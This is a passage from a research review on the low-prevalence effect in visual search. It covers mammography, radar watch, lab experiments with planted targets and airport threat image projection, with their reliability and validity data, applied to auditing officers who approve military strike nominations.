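False positives were also less common in the clinic (20% of healthy cases, compared with 27% in the session), though the difference was not statistically significant. If a shift in criterion explained the whole change, false positives should have fallen to about 10%. The difference between 10% and 20% is only five mammograms, so this is weak evidence that the radiologists' sensitivity was also lower in the clinic.

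The two settings differed in more than prevalence. In the session, calling a healthy woman back for more tests had no consequences, which could have made the radiologists readier to report cancer. In the clinic, only one radiologist read each inserted case, so Evans and colleagues had to treat the whole practice as a single observer. They argue that radiologists should have been more motivated in the clinic, where the patients appeared to be real, and that this would have reduced misses there. A cleaner design would be difficult because radiologists would notice at once if half of their patients had cancer, and a laboratory version at 1% prevalence would require thousands of healthy mammograms.

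In 2003, Gur and colleagues found that prevalence did not affect how accurately radiologists detected disease. The study appeared to show that radiologists were immune to the low-prevalence effect, and Fleck and Mitroff later cited it in support of their argument. Gur and colleagues measured accuracy as the area under the curve that plots hits against false alarms at every possible criterion. Like d′, this area reflects sensitivity and is unaffected by a change in criterion. When Gur and colleagues reanalysed the data in 2008, they found that the radiologists' confidence ratings had changed with prevalence in a way that fits a criterion shift.

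The clinic study is also the closest precedent here for planting known cases in a professional's queue. The researchers invented patient histories and kept the cases out of the official record. Radiologists who tried to file an abnormal report on one saw a notice that it was a test. Evans and colleagues suggest that hospitals could routinely use the same method to audit how many cancers their radiologists miss.

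### Watching a continuous display

Tasks in which people monitor a continuous display are a useful check on Fleck and Mitroff's explanation, because they have no "absent" key to press too soon.

Peter Colquhoun and Alan Baddeley ran early experiments of this kind in the 1960s. People watched arrays of circles that changed automatically, and were supposed to respond when one circle was slightly larger than the others. They missed a greater share of the larger circles when these were rare.

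In *Target-rate effect in continuous visual search*, students watched 35 disks change colour for 15 minutes at a time and pressed a key whenever one turned green. Each disk stayed green for about two seconds. A disk turned green 60 times in one session and 10 times in the other. In the session with 10, the students missed a larger share of the green disks and responded more slowly to the ones they caught. In a later experiment, they looked for upright bars among four or twelve rotating ones. With four bars, which made the task easy, they missed 6% of frequent targets and 9% of rare ones. The gap was wider with twelve.

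That later experiment also tested whether people are less alert when little happens. Seven times in each session, the screen dimmed for a twentieth of a second, and the students had to respond. They did so about equally well whether upright bars were frequent or rare, so rarity seems to affect the search for a particular target more than general alertness. The evidence is weak, because seven dimmings per session cannot rule out a modest difference, and a change across the whole screen may catch the attention of someone who is barely watching.

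Becker and colleagues, however, mention a study of continuous displays by Muhl-Richardson and colleagues that found no effect of prevalence on accuracy, possibly because targets were on the screen for only a small part of the time in both conditions. Becker and colleagues' own moving displays produced some of the worst detection rates in this literature. People noticed only 37% of targets at 10% prevalence in the first experiment, and noticed the rarer letter only 33% of the time in the second.

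Maps of where people found targets suggest why they found fewer in moving displays. In still displays they found targets across most of the screen, but in moving ones they found them mainly near the upper centre, as though they had stopped searching and waited for objects to come to them. They also raised far fewer false alarms with moving displays, 1.6% against 18.7% in the first experiment, so some of the lower detection rate may reflect greater caution. Becker worked on these experiments with a US Navy medical laboratory, and they had jobs such as sonar and radar in mind. But the moving display ran for only 24 minutes, while a naval watch lasts hours.

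### Lethal stakes

Participants in these experiments had little at stake. Fleck and Mitroff's received $15 or course credit however many targets they missed. Researchers can raise the stakes somewhat by offering rewards, and unequal rewards help people find rare targets. But in *Graded prioritisation of targets in search*, prevalence had a stronger influence than reward when the two favoured different targets. Nobody has tested whether this would hold if a miss could kill someone, and no ethics board would allow the experiment.

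The radiologists in the mammography study believed they were reading images from real patients, for whom a missed cancer could be fatal, and still missed 30% of the cancers. High stakes evidently do not prevent all misses. Whether the radiologists would have missed even more with nothing at stake is unknown, because no group read the same cases at low prevalence in a laboratory.

Stakes also work differently in a strike decision. A false alarm means further tests in a clinic and a delay at an airport, so fear of a disaster pushes both kinds of searcher toward reporting more. An officer who rejects a valid nomination, however, may leave a missile launcher free to fire on friendly troops. The severity of the two errors affects the best criterion only through their ratio. If both become a thousand times worse, the best criterion does not change, and there is no reason to expect the officer to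 reject more readily. Higher stakes might still make the officer read for longer, but combat also brings time pressure and stress. Tai and colleagues note that researchers have barely explored how expectations about prevalence affect people who must be both fast and accurate under stress.

Laboratory researchers also know the right answer to every search, because they put the T on the screen themselves. But whether a military target nomination was valid may depend on intelligence that arrives months later or on a legal judgment that experts dispute. Nobody can calculate a miss rate without an agreed answer, so a military would need at least some nominations whose status it had settled in advance to measure its own.

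## Experiments that add known targets to improve detection

Experimenters have tried for more than sixty years to reduce misses by adding known targets. People usually find more of the real targets when the added ones resemble them. It is less clear whether they get better at telling targets from harmless items or just become more willing to report a target.

### Artificial signals on radar watch

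A radar operator could watch a screen for hours without seeing an enemy aircraft. Researchers tried to help people in such jobs by adding artificial signals, which the workers had to report in the same way as real ones. William Garvey and colleagues tested the method for the US Navy in 1959, and Robert Wilkinson tried it on an inspection task in 1964. This research suggested that people detect more real signals when artificial ones appear among them.

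Experimenters know when an artificial signal has appeared, so they can also give immediate feedback on it. This is useful in practice but makes any benefit harder to explain. Detection might improve because the added signals give people more to find and do during a dull watch, because the feedback tells them how well they are doing, or both.

Artificial signals could also prevent misses by keeping the operator's eyes on the screen, even if they didn't change how the operator judged doubtful blips. Visual search experiments are closer to the approval queue, where each nomination stays until someone answers it.

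### Second searchers and slower searches

In the 2007 paper *Low target prevalence is a stubborn source of errors in visual search tasks*, Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues reported their attempts to eliminate the low-prevalence effect. They tried seven manipulations, according to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*. Some added targets, while others changed how people searched.

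One possible remedy is to add a second searcher. If two people each miss 40% of weapons and their misses are unrelated, both will miss the same weapon only 16% of the time. *Errors in Low Prevalence Visual Search* (2010), a conference abstract that appears to be an early report of the same work, describes a test in which two people independently searched the same sequence of bags. Their joint error rate was only slightly lower than a single searcher's, because the extra misses at low prevalence were not independent.

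Later researchers give nearly opposite assessments of adding a second searcher. Weijia Chen and Piers Howe, in *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* (2016), call double reading a particularly poor strategy against the prevalence effect, because the two readers tend to miss the same targets. Kunar, Moronfolu and Jagota (2025), in *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*, list it among the methods that work, citing both the 2007 paper and a later study by Kunar's group. Both assessments can be right if a second searcher finds some extra targets, but far fewer than if the two searchers' errors were independent. A second officer in the approval queue would see the same long run of valid nominations as the first, and could become careless in the same way.

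Wolfe's group also tried to make people search longer by showing them a "speeding ticket", a warning that appeared when they answered "absent" too quickly compared with the time they usually took to find a target. The bags combined real X-ray images of weapons and other objects. Without warnings, observers missed 18% of the guns and knives at 50% prevalence and 40% at 1%. The warnings slowed their "absent" answers by about 0.7 seconds, but they still missed 40% of the weapons at 2% prevalence.

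Becker and colleagues' probe trials helped people find more targets with a much smaller increase in search time. The tasks differed, but the comparison suggests that how people use extra time matters more than how much of it they take.

### Decoys from the same category

A decoy is a frequent target that people have to report but that matters little in itself. In one of the 2007 experiments, as Chen and Howe describe it, observers looked for guns, which appeared in 1% of the displays, and water bottles, which appeared in 44%, so they had reason to answer "present" almost half the time. The bottles didn't reduce the miss rate for guns, as they should have if people missed guns out of a habit of answering "absent".

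Decoys helped when they belonged to the same category as the rare target. Observers looking for "any tool" found a rare tool more often if another tool appeared frequently. The benefit may have been modest, since Peltier and Becker, in their summary of the same paper, list only one successful remedy, and it is a different one.

This strengthens the case for varying planted targets, but the experiments don't establish what puts two targets in the same category. Tools come in many shapes, so resemblance is probably not the only reason a frequent tool helped observers find a rare one. The instruction to find "any tool" may have led observers to treat all tools as one kind of target, whereas a gun and a bottle remained separate targets. Appearance probably matters too, as it did when Son and colleagues had people alternate between two searches.

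Invalid strike nominations share few visible features. One might have the wrong coordinates, while another might identify the right building at an hour when it is full of civilians. Planting one kind of error could make officers more alert to the other if they think of both as reasons to reject, but it could be as useless as the water bottles if they check for each problem separately. Nobody has tested this with nominations, so for now it is safer to plant every kind of error that officers need to catch.

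### Bursts of frequent targets

Peltier and Becker name bursts as the successful remedy. A burst is a short block of searches in which targets are common. Observers began with 300 practice searches at 50% prevalence. They then searched 1,000 displays at 2% prevalence without feedback, interrupted by ten bursts of 40 displays. Half the displays in each burst contained a target, and observers got feedback on their answers during the bursts.

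The observers missed rare targets at no higher a rate than frequent ones. They also raised more false alarms, so their sensitivity stayed about the same. The criterion account predicts this result, because the observers continued to judge the ordinary displays as though targets were common.

The bursts added a lot of searching, with 400 extra displays to help people find about 20 targets in 1,000 ordinary ones. Bursts also need repeating, because their effect wears off over a few dozen searches, according to Chen and Howe. Wolfe's observers got an average of one burst per 100 ordinary displays. They received no feedback between bursts, which may have helped because feedback would have reminded them how rare targets were.

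In *Prevalence effects in newly trained airport checkpoint screeners* (2013), Wolfe, Brunelli and colleagues tested the method on 125 new US airport officers as part of the final evaluation after training. The officers searched simulated bags in five blocks. In the first three, at most 5% of the bags contained a threat and the officers received no feedback. In the fourth, half contained a threat and the officers received feedback on their answers. The last block returned to low prevalence.

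The officers found a larger share of threats in the fourth block than in the first three. More importantly, they also did better in the last block than in the first three, and were more willing to report a threat. Chen and Howe note that the officers' sensitivity also increased. The burst always came after three blocks of searching, though, so practice could explain part of the improvement. The experiment also can't show how long the benefit would have lasted on the job.

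### Catch trials instead of a second reader

The experiments by Chen and Howe are the closest laboratory test of planting targets throughout a working queue. In the Australian state of Victoria, two radiologists read every mammogram, and a third gives an opinion if they disagree. Chen and Howe wondered whether a screening service could make better use of the second radiologist's time. In their alternative, only one person reads each image, which frees time for many extra images, called catch trials, that all contain a target. They hoped to show that the method worked in a laboratory and then arrange a large clinical trial.

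In the first experiment, participants looked for a faint T on a noisy background. A T appeared in 4% of the ordinary images. Another 4% contained a similar-looking L, representing a benign tumour, that participants had to ignore. Catch trials raised the prevalence of Ts to 44%, which requires about 71 planted images for every 100 ordinary ones.

The planted Ts looked exactly like the others. Chen and Howe told participants that these Ts had been added to make targets more common, and that they would get feedback only on those images. They disclosed this because a clinic could not deceive its radiologists. In a second experiment, fuzzy-edged disks represented malignant tumours and sharp-edged disks represented benign ones, which made targets harder to tell from the background.

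In both experiments, other participants acted as reviewers. With double reading, they settled disagreements between the two readers. With catch trials, they checked the ordinary images in which the single reader had reported a target. Chen and Howe scored the team's final answers for ordinary images only.

They then repeatedly drew new samples from their data to estimate the odds that each measure was higher with catch trials than with double reading. Odds of 9 to 1 mean that the measure was higher with catch trials in about 90% of these samples. The table gives these odds and the average time readers took to answer "absent".

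| Catch trials compared with double reading | Faint Ts | Fuzzy disks |
|---|---|---|
| Odds of a higher hit rate | 9 to 1 | 9 to 1 |
| Odds of a higher false alarm rate | 6 to 1 | Over 1,000 to 1 |
| Odds of higher sensitivity | 3.2 to 1 | 0.85 to 1 |
| Odds of a less conservative criterion | 11 to 1 | 11 to 1 |
| Time to answer "absent", double reading | 13.5 seconds | 15.2 seconds |
| Time to answer "absent", catch trials | 22.8 seconds | 14.9 seconds |

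The planted targets probably made people more willing to report a target, and the teams probably found more targets. But a conventional one-sided test would require odds of about 19 to 1, and only the increase in false alarms for fuzzy disks reaches that. Each experiment had only seven pairs of double readers, and 13 of those 14 people also served as single readers, so the experiments could have missed a moderate improvement in sensitivity.

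The false alarm rate almost tripled in the second experiment, to about 20%. Chen and Howe considered this too high for a cancer screening service. They also found no convincing gain in sensitivity, so they advised against a clinical trial.

Despite this result, planted targets may still help someone who works alone. Chen and Howe compared one reader who had planted targets with two readers who had none. The single reader had no colleague to find what they missed, yet the teams with catch trials still probably found more targets. In an approval queue where one officer reviews each nomination, planted targets would not replace a second reader, so they might add more than they did in this comparison. But the officer would need extra time to review them and would probably reject more valid nominations.

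The number of planted targets also limits how far the experiment's results apply to ordinary testing programmes. If 20 of every 1,000 nominations were invalid, a military would have to add 750 planted invalid ones to reach 44% prevalence. Over two-fifths of the nominations the officer reviewed would then be tests.

Becker and colleagues found with their probe trials that smaller additions can improve detection, but some amount must be too small to help. Evans and colleagues thought the old mammograms they slipped into a clinic's workload were too few to have an effect. A few planted cases can be enough to measure how often people miss targets without reducing the number they miss.

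### Why sensitivity improves in some experiments

Bursts and catch trials consistently make people more willing to report a target, but sensitivity increases only in some experiments. Chen and Howe cite increases in the study of airport officers and in a study by Evans, Tambouret and Evered (2011) of cytologists, who examine cells for signs of cervical cancer. They suggest that frequent targets can increase sensitivity only where rare targets have reduced it. In Wolfe's 2007 experiments, people distinguished targets from harmless items equally well at low and high prevalence, so the bursts had no lost sensitivity to restore. The airport officers and cytologists were less sensitive when targets were rare, and recovered when targets became common.

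This explanation fits the burst experiments, but it predicted the wrong result for the fuzzy disks. Chen and Howe had expected catch trials to increase sensitivity because clinic data from Evans and colleagues suggested that rarity reduces sensitivity to tumours. Those data were weak evidence, and disks on a noisy background may differ too much from mammograms. The experiments that Caruso and colleagues pooled also had mixed results for sensitivity.

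People may also learn from the feedback. A newly trained officer still has much to learn about how a dismantled gun looks in an X-ray, and a block full of threats offers plenty of practice, whereas someone looking for a T already knows what it looks like. If learning explains the gain in sensitivity, the gain should outlast the burst, while a change in criterion fades. Learning is not a complete explanation either, since feedback on planted disks brought no clear gain even though the disks were unfamiliar.

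Another possibility is that people examine more of each image and so find targets they would otherwise never have looked at, without becoming less strict about any one object. The response times in Chen and Howe's experiments are consistent with this. With the faint Ts, people spent about nine seconds longer on an image before answering "absent", and there was some sign of better sensitivity. With the disks, they spent no longer and sensitivity did not improve.

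Part of the apparent gain with the Ts may come from how Chen and Howe calculated d′. The formula does not work with a false alarm rate of zero, so they added half an error for anyone who made none. When false alarms are that rare, people can become more willing to report a target without a measurable rise in false alarms, and their extra hits then look like better sensitivity.

If planted nominations in the approval queue only change officers' criterion for rejecting, officers will catch more invalid nominations by rejecting more of everything doubtful, including valid strikes. If planted nominations lead officers to open files they used to skip, officers could catch more invalid nominations without rejecting many more valid ones. There is more room for this second improvement in the approval queue than in a search where people already examine most of the image, because officers who approve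 reflexively don't examine the files.

### False feedback

Experimenters can make targets seem more common without adding any. Schwark and colleagues did this in 2012 with false feedback. When observers correctly answered that a display held no target, the researchers told them 20% of the time that they had missed one. The observers then found more of the rare targets and raised more false alarms.

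Observers in that experiment also gained points for right answers and lost them for wrong ones, so the false feedback may not have produced the effect alone. Kunar and colleagues removed the points. They gave 60 people without medical training 500 mammograms to search, 20 of which contained a tumour. Two groups periodically saw a message comparing their performance with an invented average of 20% of cancers missed. One group read that they were missing about 40%, and the other about 16.5%. A third group received no feedback.

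People who believed they were doing badly missed fewer cancers than the other groups. They also took longer to answer "absent" and raised more false alarms, but their sensitivity did not reliably change. Praise did not affect performance, although the people who received it reported feeling the most motivated. Those who searched most thoroughly rated their own effort lowest, so a supervisor could not have identified them by asking how hard they had tried.

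In the next experiment, people read false messages saying that they were missing too many cancers and were also wrong on 15 to 18% of the healthy images, compared with an invented average of 5%. False alarms increased compared with a group that received no feedback, although the messages should have discouraged them, and misses did not reliably decrease. With 20 people in each group and 20 cancers per person, the experiment could have been too small to detect a modest benefit, but the results do not support the idea that criticising both errors reduces both.

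False feedback would be a poor tool for weapon approval even if it worked better. An officer told that a valid nomination was invalid would learn to reject the wrong nominations, and would have reason to distrust all later feedback after discovering the deception. Planted nominations avoid both problems because the feedback on them can be true.

Kunar and colleagues also tested honest ways to motivate people. Signing a pledge to search carefully reduced misses and improved sensitivity in a search for a T among Ls, but did not help people searching mammograms. In the mammogram task, people who read an emotive passage about the medical importance of the work missed fewer cancers than those who read a neutral passage about breast screening. Their false alarms did not reliably increase, though their criterion became less conservative. The participants had no patients, so the passage may have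 given them a sense of importance that professionals already have. An officer who approves strikes already knows that lives depend on the decision, but a reminder may still help by the four-hundredth nomination.

### Remedies that add no targets

Changing the instructions may work as well as changing prevalence. In *Eliminating the Low-Prevalence Effect in Visual Search With a Remarkably Simple Strategy*, Taylor, Hilchey and colleagues (2022) asked people to pick out the object most similar to the target in every display, whether or not the target was there. This method, which they called similarity search, required no training. In three experiments with about 40 adults each, people showed a strong low-prevalence effect under normal instructions, but the researchers detected none when they gave the new instruction with the same displays.

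In similarity search, people must pick a best candidate from every display and can't answer "nothing here", so a long run of displays without a target doesn't teach them that searching is pointless. In a real inspection, however, someone still has to decide whether that candidate is a gun or a hair dryer. The rarity of guns could make that person more reluctant to call it a gun, even if it no longer shortened the search.

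An equivalent for strike approval would be to require the officer to state the strongest reason to doubt each nomination before deciding on it. That would make it harder to approve a file unread, and it would leave a record that a supervisor could check. But an officer handling four hundred files a night might start typing the same stock phrase for each one. Similarity search avoids this problem in the laboratory because each display has different objects to choose from, so the officer would need to be asked for something equally specific to the file.

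Another approach is to teach people what harmless items look like. *Improved X-ray baggage screening sensitivity with ‘targetless’ search training* describes four experiments in which novices learned to recognise 14 categories of objects that passengers may carry in cabin bags. They could then search simulated bags effectively by recognising what was allowed, and their sensitivity improved. This is promising for targets that nobody can describe in advance, which planted tests are poorly suited to because someone has to think of an error before planting it. However, the method depends on harmless items falling into familiar categories, and a school that software has labelled as a barracks may look like an ordinary barracks in the file.

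## Threat image projection at airports and what its records show

Laboratory experiments plant a few dozen or a few hundred targets per person. Threat image projection (TIP), the airports' version of the method, planted about 1.2 million at one European airport in four years. Its records are good evidence on whether screeners who find planted threats also find real ones, but much weaker evidence on whether planting threats improves detection of real ones.

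### One projection, step by step

*Reliability and validity of threat image projection data* (Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, 2025) describes how TIP worked at that airport. Screeners rotated between four checkpoint positions, usually about every 20 minutes. Anyone taking over the X-ray monitor logged in with a personal ID, so the software could record who gave each answer.

From time to time, the software takes a fictional threat item (a stored X-ray image of a bomb, gun, knife or other weapon) from its library and places it at a random position in the image of a passenger's bag as the bag goes through the machine. X-ray images show materials in different colours and overlapping objects as darker areas. The software therefore has to adjust the item's colour and brightness to match whatever lies above or below it, so that the screener sees a single merged image.

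A screener who suspects a threat presses a button, and a message immediately shows whether the image contained a projection. If it did, the system records a hit and the screener examines the image again without the projection, because the bag could still contain a real threat. If it did not, staff search the bag by hand or test it for traces of explosives. The message has to be prompt and clear because staff may otherwise mistake a projection for a real bomb and close the checkpoint, which has happened before.

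If the screener does not report the projected item within a set time, the system records a miss and displays a message that a threat was present. No message appears when a screener correctly passes an ordinary bag, so screeners do not get the constant confirmation that probably makes people in the laboratory less willing to report a target. They also get no message when they miss a real bomb.

### Projected items and whole-bag images

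Cabin baggage screeners often sit beside the X-ray machine and can see the bags going into it. They would notice if the monitor showed a suitcase when a rucksack had gone in, so the software has to add an image of a threat to the X-ray image of the real bag.

Screeners of hold baggage often work out of sight of the bags, so their software can show a combined threat image, which is a stored image of an entire bag with a threat already inside. Hofer and Schwaninger (2005), in *Using threat image projection data for assessing individual screener performance*, analysed both kinds of TIP. For the hold baggage version, police experts had chosen 64 bombs, and each one appeared in eight bags of varying difficulty. The library also contained an image of each bag without its bomb.

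The airport can use the harmless bags to measure false alarms because it knows they contain no threat. In cabin baggage, a screener who stops a bag without a projection may have found a real knife, so the stop is not necessarily a false alarm. Buser and colleagues also note that screeners reject many bags for breaking other rules, such as the limit on liquids. Their airport's system recorded only the total number of these rejections, so they could not calculate a false alarm rate.

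A screener's hit rate is hard to interpret without a false alarm rate. Among the 333 cabin screeners in Hofer and Schwaninger's study, the rate of alarms on bags without a projection ranged from 0% to 19%. A screener who stops nearly one in five of these bags will find more projected guns than an equally skilled colleague who stops almost none.

An officer reviewing a strike nomination sees a file and not the building, much as a hold baggage screener works only from an image. A military could therefore plant complete files, including valid ones, and measure wrongful rejections as well as wrongful approvals.

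### Libraries, projection rates and retraining

Screeners who see the same projected gun often enough learn to recognise that image. The European Commission's *Commission Regulation (EC) No 23/2008* (2008) therefore called for airports to enlarge and refresh their image libraries regularly. It also called for minimum and maximum projection rates, but put the detailed requirements in a secret annex because publishing them could help people evade security controls.

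Buser and colleagues report that projected threat images usually appear in roughly 1% to 4% of bags. Schwaninger (2004), in *Increasing Efficiency in Airport Security Screening*, gave an earlier range of roughly 0.5% to 2%. The rate at the airport Buser and colleagues studied was 2.9%.

That airport had two libraries of about 1,000 images, each showing roughly 250 threats from four angles. Bombs made up at least 60% of the images. The airport said it replaced at least 10% of the images every year. A screener who worked there for all four years would have seen about 2,760 projections on average, or perhaps four or five for each threat in the libraries. Some screeners may well have come to recognise particular items.

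QinetiQ, an outside contractor, creates the threat items used in the UK and reviews the libraries that other firms build from them, according to its *Aviation Security Performance Improvement Using Threat Image Projection (TIP)*.

Screeners at many EU airports may have to retrain if their hit rate is low. A training provider's page, Airport Suppliers' *Security Training & Consultancy*, describes an evaluation every four months, based on at least 80 projections, with a pass mark of 75%. If a screener has seen fewer than 80, the evaluation period continues until they reach that number.

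Luck would affect some of these results. A screener who finds 80% of projections in the long run has about a one-in-ten chance of falling below the 75% pass mark on a random set of 80, and one who finds 70% has about a one-in-five chance of passing.

The United States has a similar rule with a monthly target, according to *Aviation Security* (Grover, 2016), Senate testimony from the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress. A month usually provides fewer projections than four months, so luck may affect the results more. The results were also of limited use for improving training nationally. GAO reported in 2016 that airports had failed to send complete TIP results to the national database in every year it examined, partly because their software was incompatible.

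### How many projections a score needs

A low score justifies retraining only if it reflects the screener's performance rather than an unlucky set of difficult images. Psychologists call the consistency of a score its reliability. A reliability of 0.7 means that 70% of the variation in people's scores comes from real differences between them and 30% from measurement error.

Buser and colleagues measured the reliability of TIP scores using 1,199,838 projections seen by 728 screeners between July 2015 and June 2019. They used the split-half method, dividing each screener's projections into two halves by putting them in date order, pairing neighbouring ones and randomly assigning one of each pair to each half. They then calculated every screener's hit rate in both halves and checked how closely the two sets of scores agreed. They repeated this 10,000 times and averaged the results to reduce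 the effect of any particular split.

The correlation between the halves gives the reliability of a test half as long as the original. The Spearman–Brown formula predicts how reliability changes with the length of a test:

r₂ = k r₁ / (1 + (k − 1) r₁)

Here r₁ is the reliability of the original test and r₂ is that of a test k times as long. In the first half-year, 93 projections gave a reliability of 0.7. Doubling the number of projections to 186 would give (2 × 0.7) / (1 + 0.7), or 0.82. Reaching 0.9 would take almost four times as many projections as reaching 0.7.

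The formula comes from research on standardised tests and was not certain to work for TIP, where every image combines a random threat with a different passenger's bag. Buser and colleagues compared its predictions with the reliability they measured for different numbers of projections, and the two agreed closely. The table shows how many projections per screener each level of reliability required.

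| Half-year | For 0.7 | For 0.8 | For 0.9 | Screeners who saw too few for 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First (late 2015) | 93 | 159 | 357 | 25% |
| Fifth (late 2017) | 112 | 191 | 429 | 21% |
| Eighth (early 2019) | 189 | 324 | 728 | 82% |
| Average of all eight | 125 | 214 | 481 | 34% |

In the first five half-years, when the average hit rate was below 90%, screeners needed between 93 and 123 projections for their scores to reach a reliability of 0.7. The researchers based their rule of thumb of about 100 projections on these figures. A reliability of 0.7 is enough to compare groups of screeners, but testing guidelines recommend at least 0.8, and ideally more than 0.9, when a score has consequences for an individual. By the same formula, the 80 projections given on the training provider's page would have produced a reliability of about 0.67 in the first half-year and 0.50 in the last.

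Reliability fell because hit rates rose. When nearly all screeners find more than 90% of the projections, the real differences between them can only be small, and luck accounts for more of the remaining variation. Measurement error shrank over the four years, but the differences between screeners shrank faster. A high average hit rate can therefore make TIP less useful for finding the weakest screeners. Buser and colleagues recommend replacing the easiest items when the average approaches 90%.

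A record of hits and misses on projected items cannot show why hit rates had risen. Screeners may have become better at finding threats through experience or training, which would improve security, or they may only have become familiar with the projected images, which would not.

If officers working through an approval queue differed as much as screeners do, each would also need roughly 100 tests. If 2.9% of nominations were planted, an officer would have to review about 3,450 to see 100 planted ones. At 400 nominations a night, that would take nine nights, and seeing the 481 planted ones needed on average for a reliability of 0.9 would take about six weeks. An officer who handles ten nominations a day would need almost a year to see 100.

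Hofer and Schwaninger's earlier results show how much the choice of images affects the consistency of screeners' hit rates. They correlated each screener's hit rate on odd days with the rate on even days. For cabin baggage, the correlation was only 0.19 with one month of data and 0.33 with seven months. For hold baggage, it was 0.70 with one month and 0.94 with sixteen. The cabin screeners had practised with the same image library for several weeks, and most of them found nearly every threat. The hold images were harder, and each bomb always appeared in the same place in the same bag, which removed much of the random variation in difficulty.

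Hofer and Schwaninger did not correct for splitting their data in half. The Spearman–Brown formula would raise the seven-month reliability for cabin baggage from 0.33 to about 0.50, which is still low. Buser and colleagues' higher figures suggest that the low reliability came from the easy image library and not from cabin TIP in general.

In a 2004 paper, Schwaninger proposed a system that adapts to each screener by starting with easy threats and introducing harder ones as the screener improves. This could make TIP better for training but would spoil comparisons between screeners, since a skilled screener would face harder images than a weak one. The system therefore had a separate testing mode, in which perhaps 30% to 50% of projections would come from a standard set shown equally often to everyone.

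### Scores compared with covert tests

A reliable score could still measure the wrong thing, such as skill at spotting computer-generated images. Covert tests check for this by using real objects. An auditor poses as a passenger and tries to carry a prohibited item through the checkpoint.

Buser and colleagues analysed 1,184 covert tests (1,194 in some parts of the paper) in which the test item was in a cabin bag. They compared each result with the same screener's TIP hit rate in the six months before and after the test. They accounted for the type of item, the checkpoint, the X-ray machine and the difficulty of the test in their statistical model.

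Screeners with higher TIP scores found more of the real items. For each increase of one standard deviation in the TIP hit rate, the odds of finding the item were 1.46 times as high, according to the paper's table of results. The paper's text gives 1.48, but 1.46 matches the underlying coefficient. Screeners found 79% of the items on average, so an odds ratio of 1.46 means that a screener one standard deviation above the mean TIP hit rate would find about 85%, and a screener one standard deviation below it would find about 72%.

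That difference is useful and very unlikely to be due to chance, but the difficulty of the item mattered much more. The model predicts that, at the same checkpoint, a screener with an average TIP score would find a gun in about 82% of the easiest tests and 35% of the hardest. Some of this gap may reflect hindsight, because the airport's quality control team reassessed the difficulty of each test after learning the result.

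The comparison also cannot show that TIP measures sensitivity, because a screener who readily stops bags will do well on both projections and covert tests, even with only average ability to tell threats from harmless objects. This matters little to an airport that mainly wants to know who will stop a bomb. It would matter more for strike approval, where an officer could get a perfect score on planted invalid nominations by rejecting everything.

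Buser and colleagues describe an earlier comparison, made in 2017 by Stephen Mitroff and two co-authors while testing whether a mobile game could assess screeners' ability. TIP scores and covert test results had a correlation of 0.31 in one set of data and no correlation in another. Mitroff's team concluded that the validity of TIP remained unclear.

Covert tests are too infrequent to measure individual screeners well, which could explain some of the inconsistency. In Buser and colleagues' data, the average screener had only 2.5 covert tests but more than 1,000 projections. Luck affects two or three results so much that even a perfect measure of skill would predict them poorly. The larger study is therefore better evidence that TIP scores are related to real detection, although it covers only one airport and one type of TIP.

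TIP scores are less trustworthy as estimates of how many real threats a screener would catch. Screeners detected a higher share of projected threats than of threats in covert tests, and Buser and colleagues warn against assuming that someone who finds 90% of projected threats would find 90% of real ones. TIP scores are better suited to comparing screeners, or to comparing an airport's results over time if its images stay equally difficult.

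Covert tests can also be misleading. Grover told the Senate that the US Transportation Security Administration (TSA) had found the pass rates from one of its own covert testing programmes unreliable. Tests by an independent contractor indicated that the TSA's figures had probably overstated its officers' performance.

Results also depend heavily on the choice of test. In 2015, Department of Homeland Security teams got weapons or explosives past US checkpoints in 95% of their attempts, according to Good Morning America. US airports were already using TIP at the time. The 95% figure covers the entire checkpoint, including body screening, so it is not the miss rate for X-ray images.

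Airports therefore need both TIP and covert tests. TIP collects far more data on each screener, but it tests only how well they read X-ray images, while a covert test can also reveal a careless hand search. The European Commission's *Annex to the Commission Regulation amending Regulation (EC) No 300/2008* (2025), a draft of new EU rules, would require national authorities to test the screening of passengers and cabin baggage at airports with more than 2 million passengers a year. It would also require them to manage quality control independently of the people who carry out the security measures.

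### Projections that look artificial

TIP scores would be a poor guide to screeners' skill if screeners found projections mainly because the images looked fake. In their 2022 study, Riz à Porta and colleagues first interviewed nine screeners about signs that a threat was a projection. None had noticed clues outside the image, such as a delay or a noise from the computer, but several had seen projected threats in impossible or unlikely positions.

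The researchers then had 51 screeners rate a sample of 600 projections from their airport. The screeners judged 34% unrealistic, for one or both of two reasons. In 24% of the sample, the software had made a visible error, called an artefact. For instance, a bomb might appear to pass through the solid heel of a shoe, or lie at an odd angle among neatly packed objects. In 26% of the sample, the weapon was more exposed than any sensible attacker would leave it.

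Most of these projections were in trays of loose items such as shoes, jackets and keys. Screeners judged 65% of the projections in trays unrealistic, compared with 8% of those in bags. An airport could avoid most of the problem by projecting threats only into bags, but screeners might then learn to pay less attention to trays. Riz à Porta and colleagues recommend projecting threats into trays less often, but not stopping entirely.

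In *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening*, Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2025) tested whether artefacts make threats easier to find. They showed the projections from the earlier study to 83 other professional screeners in a simulated screening task. Each searched 600 images, a quarter of which contained a threat.

Threats at an odd angle were easier to find, but threats that seemed to pass through other objects were not. The researchers suggest that screeners notice an unusual angle before they recognise the object. A screener can notice that a bomb seems to pass through a shoe only after telling the two apart, and by then has probably found the bomb.

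Bad alignment had a small effect on the overall score. Using a statistical model, the researchers estimate that screeners would miss a badly aligned threat about 6.5 percentage points more often if it were properly aligned. Only about one projection in six had this flaw, so removing it would raise the airport's overall miss rate from 11.7% to about 12.8%. The 12.8% is an estimate because the researchers did not test corrected images.

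They also argue that screeners cannot have relied on artefacts alone, because screeners at the airport found 88% of the projections and only about a sixth of the projections were badly aligned. Screeners could still have used artefacts as one clue among several.

Easy hiding places inflated the detection rate much more. When the researchers excluded projections in simple bags and trays, the rate fell by about 10 percentage points. An attacker would probably choose a cluttered bag, so TIP overestimates how well screeners would do against a real attack, even when its images look convincing. Similarly, planted strike nominations could look authentic and still contain errors that are much easier to spot than the ones officers need to catch.

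These results come from X-ray machines that show each bag from a single angle, but many newer machines produce three-dimensional scans. *A Reference Architecture for Plausible Threat Image Projection (TIP)* (Wang, Megherbi and Breckon, 2020) presents a method of adding threats to such scans. People rated about 90% of the resulting images good and fewer than 3% bad. These ratings do not establish whether screeners could learn to recognise the artificial images over months of work.

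### How hit rates change during a session

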